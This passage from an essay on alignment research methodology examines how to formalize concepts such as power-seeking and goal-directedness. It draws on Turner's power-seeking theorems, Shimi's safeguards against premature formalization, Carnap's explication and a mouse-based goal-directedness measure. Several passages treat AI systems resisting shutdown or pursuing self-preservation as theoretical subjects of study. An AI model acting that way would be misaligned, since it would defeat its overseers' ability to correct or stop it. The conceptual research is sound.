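Turner later became much more critical of the work. In a July 2022 LessWrong post, "Reward is not the optimization target", he argued that reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the system during training. He thinks it doesn't follow that the trained system will want reward or act as the best policy for obtaining it would. The 2021 theorems are about best policies. By 2024 he no longer endorsed one of his posts explaining them, although he still considered its technical explanations correct. He has also written that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking.

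He now also distrusts arguments that count possibilities to predict what training will produce. He cites the example of a neural network trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, but networks trained this way generalize to new problems.

Richard Ngo had told Turner early on that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner answered that one can start with a simplified model, a "spherical cow", and then add the real differences that matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon, and that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than like skill. Turner eventually wrote that Ngo had been very right. He still thinks the theorems offer something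 interesting about systems that plan with goals of their own. A follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli no longer requires perfect behaviour, but Thorstad points out that its extension to advanced trained systems is a conjecture.

Shimi was right that simple mathematics could make an intuition about power precise. But the formalization was not accurate enough to answer the questions people had about trained AI systems and power over humanity.

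### Five safeguards

Shimi has no cure for either trap. He thinks most of the trouble with obsessive formalization would disappear if people didn't fall in love with their formulas, because they would then look for failures on their own. Since he and others do fall in love with them, he offers some habits, partly borrowed from researchers he admires. He presents these as remedies for the first trap, though several also help with the second.

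One safeguard is to be extremely suspicious of a feeling of certainty. A clean formula inspires more confidence than is justified, and suspicion corrects for this without requiring researchers to throw out every formalization that lacks a complete argument. The feeling can only prompt a researcher to check the formula before building on it, not show where it is wrong. Such a check might have caught the explainability score that ran backwards.

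To check a formalization, Shimi suggests a pre-mortem, which means imagining that it has failed and looking for where. This works better for people who can act as if they really believe it has failed. He had recently searched for cases where his current formalization of goal-directedness barely separated a goal from its opposite. If a measure gave a chess player nearly the same score for trying to win as for trying to lose, it would plainly be leaving something out. Pre-mortems are good for catching formulas that work on familiar examples but fail on strange ones. A pre-mortem on Turner's model might have turned up a case like Dreamland.

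Another habit, which Shimi learned from Garrabrant, is to refuse to formalize for some time. Garrabrant's work involves the kind of abstraction common in category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, but he keeps ideas and problems vague until they settle into a final formal shape, whereas category theorists do everything formally. In the meantime, one can collect examples that do and do not fall under the concept, or try to explain it without mathematics. Waiting guards against committing to a formula before knowing what it has to do, and removes the temptation to polish a definition for elegance while the idea is still changing.

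Wentworth suggests starting from a single application, formalizing the concept only for that, and unifying the results later. The researcher works backwards from the application to find what it needs, where the hard parts are and what constraints they impose. This catches formulas that are precise about the wrong thing. For example, a researcher who starts from the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity soon finds that the definition of power has to mention other people, and that the result has to apply to trained systems.

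Finally, Shimi recommends building many toy models, contradictory ones if possible. When two attractive models contradict each other, researchers clearly can't just pick a favourite, and the contradiction may show where two intuitions conflict. Building several models is the best protection against making an arbitrary choice without noticing. For example, two models of the same robot, one with a single state for being switched off and the other with ten, can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it will resist shutdown. A researcher who had built both would have known that the number of states caused the difference.

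Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) turns a similar search for failures into a cooperative game. A Builder proposes a plan for safe AI and states its assumptions, and a Breaker looks for counterexamples. Demski also gives a sign of when to formalize, which Shimi's list lacks. The arguments start out informal, and once the Breaker can raise only fiddly technical objections, the plan is plausible enough to need more exact terms. The words to deconfuse are the vague ones that keep getting in the way. A commenter worried that the game leads people to abandon promising approaches over speculative dangers. Demski replied that the Builder can argue that a counterexample is unlikely.

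### Readers who should do the opposite

Shimi expects his advice to do the most harm to researchers trained in philosophy or the social sciences other than economics. People in those fields rarely formalize anything, and some frown on it, so they already have much of the suspicion of formalization that he is trying to instil in mathematicians. He encourages them to make more mathematical models, and hopes his remarks on complexity and generality will persuade them to try simple ones.

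## How to tell whether a concept has become clearer

In MIRI's 2018 update, Nate Soares wrote that, for the time being, people would have to discern any deconfusion in its results "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. One of his examples of progress was logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He said it gave him an interesting hint, but not a full answer, about why people say "probably" in mathematics. Outsiders had even less evidence to judge by, because MIRI had decided not to release the technical details of its newer work any time soon.

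Shimi was far more confident in 2021. He claimed that deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research, because it turns loose intuitions into something concrete and always has an application to be judged against. A proof cannot show that its definitions are the right ones, even though anyone competent can check it line by line.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Shimi judges a handle by how accurately it fits the initial intuitions and how useful it is for the application. A language succeeds if researchers can use it to build the handles they wanted, and its value then depends on how good those handles are. A translation may be a handle or a building block for one, so the same standards apply.

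Judging a language can therefore take years, because people have to build a handle with it and then use that handle. In August 2021, Shimi still found Garrabrant's Cartesian frames promising but couldn't tell whether they had completely clarified their subject.

Shimi admits that people may disagree about both accuracy and usefulness, but at least they will be disagreeing about a fixed object. Usefulness seems the more independent test, since it doesn't rest on the intuitions that were confused to begin with. However, Shimi counts even satisfying curiosity as an application, and it is hard to see how a handle could fail the test if that were all a researcher wanted. The test is much stricter if the application is a program that has to run. But many of Shimi's applications are arguments about AI risk, and researchers would have to judge whether a handle clarifies an argument mostly by abstract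 argument, as in Soares's account.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar division. It expresses the most optimism about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both, and it calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". Much of deconfusion is conceptual research in this sense.

### When a useful concept fits badly

Accuracy and usefulness can also conflict. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) discusses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of "explication", which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Similarity is roughly Shimi's accuracy, and fruitfulness is close to usefulness, though Carnap described fruitfulness more narrowly,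 as helping people state many general laws.

Carnap's example is the word "fish", which people once used for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls Piscis, and the two do not even approximately coincide. The zoologists preferred Piscis because they could connect it with other concepts and state more laws with it. Dutilh Novaes and Reck conclude that similarity and fruitfulness are bound to conflict. A new concept has to differ from the old one to reveal something the old one couldn't.

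Each gain in exactness can also leave something out. Aristotle defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, which excluded the inductions and analogies that Greek debaters also used. His formal system was narrower still, covering only two-premise arguments made of sentences such as "All A is B" or "Some A is not B". It was very useful to logicians, but it would be a poor guide to how people argued in Plato's Academy.

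How far a new definition can depart from the ordinary concept depends on the application. Zoologists defining "fish" did not need to preserve what fishermen believed about fish. But people accept the premises of an argument about AI risk partly because of ordinary intuitions about goals, so a new definition that breaks with those intuitions may leave the premises unsupported. Turner's definition of power has this problem, because his theorems are about power as he defines it, while the fear was about power over people.

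Carnap's method also suggests how to say more precisely why a definition is inaccurate. The definition may include cases that the concept excludes, as when a rock counts as having a goal because a utility function can describe it, or it may leave out cases that belong. Either way, the critic has to say what the original concept was. In 1990 John Etchemendy argued that Alfred Tarski's definition of logical consequence misses the intuitive notion. Dutilh Novaes and Reck complain that Etchemendy never said exactly what that notion is, and that this held up the debate considerably.

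Carnap recommended beginning with examples of what the word should and should not cover, much like Shimi's extensive definition. But Carnap thought these examples were part of stating the problem, while Shimi counts them as a modest kind of solution.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck also describe formulas that are useful partly because they ignore expert intuition. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicts the future price of red Bordeaux from the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rainfall of the previous winter. His formula beats forecasts based on the current prices of young wines, which largely reflect the opinions of experts who have tasted them. People can see that the formula works by comparing its predictions with the prices at which the wines later sell, but they have no comparable outcome against which to check a definition of goal-directedness.

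### What applications rule out

Before he changed his mind about applications, Shimi objected that working backward from the arguments about AI risk is circular. The argument that a goal-directed system will resist being shut down already relies on goal-directedness, the property that needs defining. A researcher who works back from the argument therefore ends up with the intuition he started with, and might as well study that intuition directly.

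A commenter replied that the two approaches were not so distinct, because someone who uses only intuitions about human goals will probably miss important ideas, and someone who uses intuitions about superintelligent systems is already close to working backward. The commenter also thought that agency, like tables or democracy, probably has no formal definition, and suggested treating it as a cluster of traits and asking which ones are useful to include. Shimi gave up the distinction, but he still wanted to find a core concept before adapting it to alignment.

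*Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, in which Shimi finally put the applications first, doesn't really refute the charge of circularity. Although the arguments depend on an intuition about goals, we can still infer from them what goal-directedness has to do.

Let G be the class of highly goal-directed systems and C the class of systems with convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation. Shimi's requirement that high goal-directedness be necessary for such subgoals means that G must contain all of C. Another application limits G from the other side. Shimi expects some systems to cause the trouble described in *Risks from Learned Optimization* without being optimizers themselves or having explicit goals, so he wants goal-directedness to be sufficient for that paper's arguments to apply. If R is the class of systems to which they apply, then

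C ⊆ G ⊆ R

A definition can now fail by being too narrow or too broad, and there may even be no definition that works. For example, a hand-written program for acquiring resources might belong to C but not to R, because the paper is about what training produces. The researcher would then have to restrict all three classes to trained systems or give up one of the applications. Either way, the researcher has learned something that intuition alone would not have shown.

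Another constraint in the post relies more on intuition. Shimi wants approval-directed systems to come out as less goal-directed than pure maximizers, but he says he has never managed to argue for this convincingly. Meeting this constraint therefore shows only that a definition matches his intuition.

Wentworth advised starting from one application, but in a comment on *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* he added that he generally doesn't expect a good result from fewer than three. He compared the method to triangulating a point on a map. A constraint is easier to recognize in one particular application, and the researcher then looks for its form in the others. Another reader pointed out that the applications should be as independent as possible. Wentworth agreed and said he looks for cases that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

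That last condition reintroduces intuition, because somebody has to judge that the phenomenon is the same. Shimi's applications are also probably less varied than Wentworth would like. They all come from one literature about dangerous AI systems, so checking a concept against every one of them could still miss an error common to that literature.

### Formalizing as a check on understanding

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), Shimi separates work on ideas, including deconfusion, from work that tests ideas experimentally or adapts existing fields such as machine learning. He notes that machine-learning conferences almost never publish conceptual work, so it lacks one of the usual outside checks. In an appendix, he repeats his warning that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization" and adds that progress does not require a formal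 version.

A commenter on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that someone who has truly resolved their confusion about a concept should need little further effort to formalize it, so being unable to do so is a warning sign that the confusion remains. The commenter borrowed Yudkowsky's question of whether one understands a property well enough to write a computer program that has it. The program needn't do anything useful, because its purpose is to check the programmer's understanding. Many productive lines of research will therefore produce formulas that look premature or even unnecessary.

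Shimi replied that this standard would exclude many of the field's most valuable ideas, such as deception and the orthogonality thesis (the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal). He agreed that someone who has *totally* deconfused a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program, but he denied that every application needs total deconfusion.

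If complete understanding always allows a formalization, then failing to find one shows that the understanding is incomplete, but finding one doesn't show that it is complete. Shimi had a formula for explainability and was still confused about the concept. The commenter thought it would be evident that a good formalization captured the essence of the concept, but judging that requires comparing the formula with the intuition, which is the accuracy test again.

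Even the negative half of the check has exceptions. Few people are confused about tables, though nobody has a formal definition of one. Wentworth would probably agree with the commenter in most cases. In a reply that appears in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that a concept with no "right" operationalization was usually confused in the first place, which allows for exceptions such as tables.

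Shimi's argument also has a gap. He shows that a half-clear concept can be enough for some purposes, but his examples are ideas that he and his colleagues already consider valuable. A sceptic who doubts that anyone has become less confused about deception will want other evidence.

The best example of formalization as a check may come from MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, told Shimi that its researchers had tried to write down a sketch of how to align an advanced AI and had immediately run into "dumb issues" with self-reference and counterfactuals, which would have been harder to notice in conversation. Bensinger also argued that Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect had produced real deconfusion, not just formalization. Shimi answered that Garrabrant's later work had called some of Pearl's assumptions into question, so even a well-grounded formalization need not be the right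 one. This is true, but it also supports Bensinger's case, because assumptions are much easier to question once they are written down.

By December 2022 Shimi had found a further use for formalization in the work of the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. Shimi thinks formalization helps because people are too familiar with what their concepts mean. Euclid's geometry, for example, allows exactly one parallel to a line through a point outside it. It fits everyday experience so well that people took it to be a property of the physical world. Nikolai Lobachevsky allowed more than one parallel, worked out the consequences, and found another geometry rather than a contradiction. Bachelard thought a mathematician has to handle points and lines as if he did not know them. A formal system makes this possible because its rules don't refer to what points and lines are like.

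One reader objected that Euclid also used axioms, and that anyone could have studied the geometry of a sphere. Shimi replied that Euclid's axioms made the everyday intuitions seem even more obvious, and that it took another round of axiomatization to escape them. Another reader posted a machine-checked proof that n + m = m + n and asked whether it would help anybody understand why it is true. Shimi agreed that formalization isn't always good, and said he only wanted to describe one surprising way it can be productive.

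In 2021 Shimi mostly treated a clash between formula and intuition as a problem with the formula. If Bachelard is right, the intuition may need correcting instead, and the accuracy test alone cannot show which one to revise. People accepted Lobachevsky's geometry, for example, because of what they could do with it.

### Goal-directedness since 2024

These standards can be applied to later research on Shimi's own test case. MacDermott and colleagues based their measure on Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

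To turn the goal into predictions, they consider every degree of success the mouse could have and take the most random behaviour that achieves it. In this simple case, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. A β of 0 gives a mouse that moves at random, and a very large β gives one that never misses. The β that best predicts the actual mouse is log 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Its score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability, minus what random guessing would give:

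0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Wentworth's objection to the explainability formula doesn't apply to this measure. Adding 90 to both utilities multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out. Multiplying the utilities by 10 doesn't change the result either, because the best β shrinks to a tenth of its old value. If β were fixed at 1 instead, multiplying the utilities would change the result. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling them would raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse behaves the same way.

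A rock scores 0 for every goal, because the score for a single decision cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of options, and a rock has only one.

However, the invariance holds for multiplication by any number except zero, including −1. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. Shimi's pre-mortem had looked for near-ties between a goal and its opposite, and this is an exact tie. MacDermott and colleagues were aware of this, noting that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They suggest making the score negative for a system that does worse than random, but leave this correction out for simplicity. The correction hardly matters for judging whether behaviour is accidental, but it matters a great deal for identifying the system's goal.

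The measure only partly meets one of Shimi's requirements. He wanted the concept to cover merely competent agents, and the 80 percent mouse gets a positive score. But he also suspected that goal-directedness has more to do with really trying than with succeeding, and a mouse with a bad nose may try as hard as any other and still score 0.19 instead of 0.69.

Often nobody knows which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. They search a class of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior, so the result depends on the class. If the class includes the goal of doing exactly what this system does, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score. Shimi excluded such goals by limiting their complexity,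 and users of the newer measure also need some restriction.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure a system's goal-directedness objectively, either from its behaviour or by looking for goals in its internal states. They find technical and conceptual problems with formalizing goals in both cases, and propose modelling goal-directedness as emerging from the interaction of several agents over time.

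If they are right, nobody will find a single number for how goal-directed a system is. This is less of a problem for a measure that is openly relative. The speed of a train depends on what one measures it against, but once that is fixed, everyone gets the same answer. Similarly, anyone who accepts a model of the mouse's situation and the goal of getting cheese will arrive at 0.19. The analogy is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting between frames of reference, but there are none for converting between sets of candidate goals. Researchers have to justify their choice of candidate goals by what they want to use the measure for.
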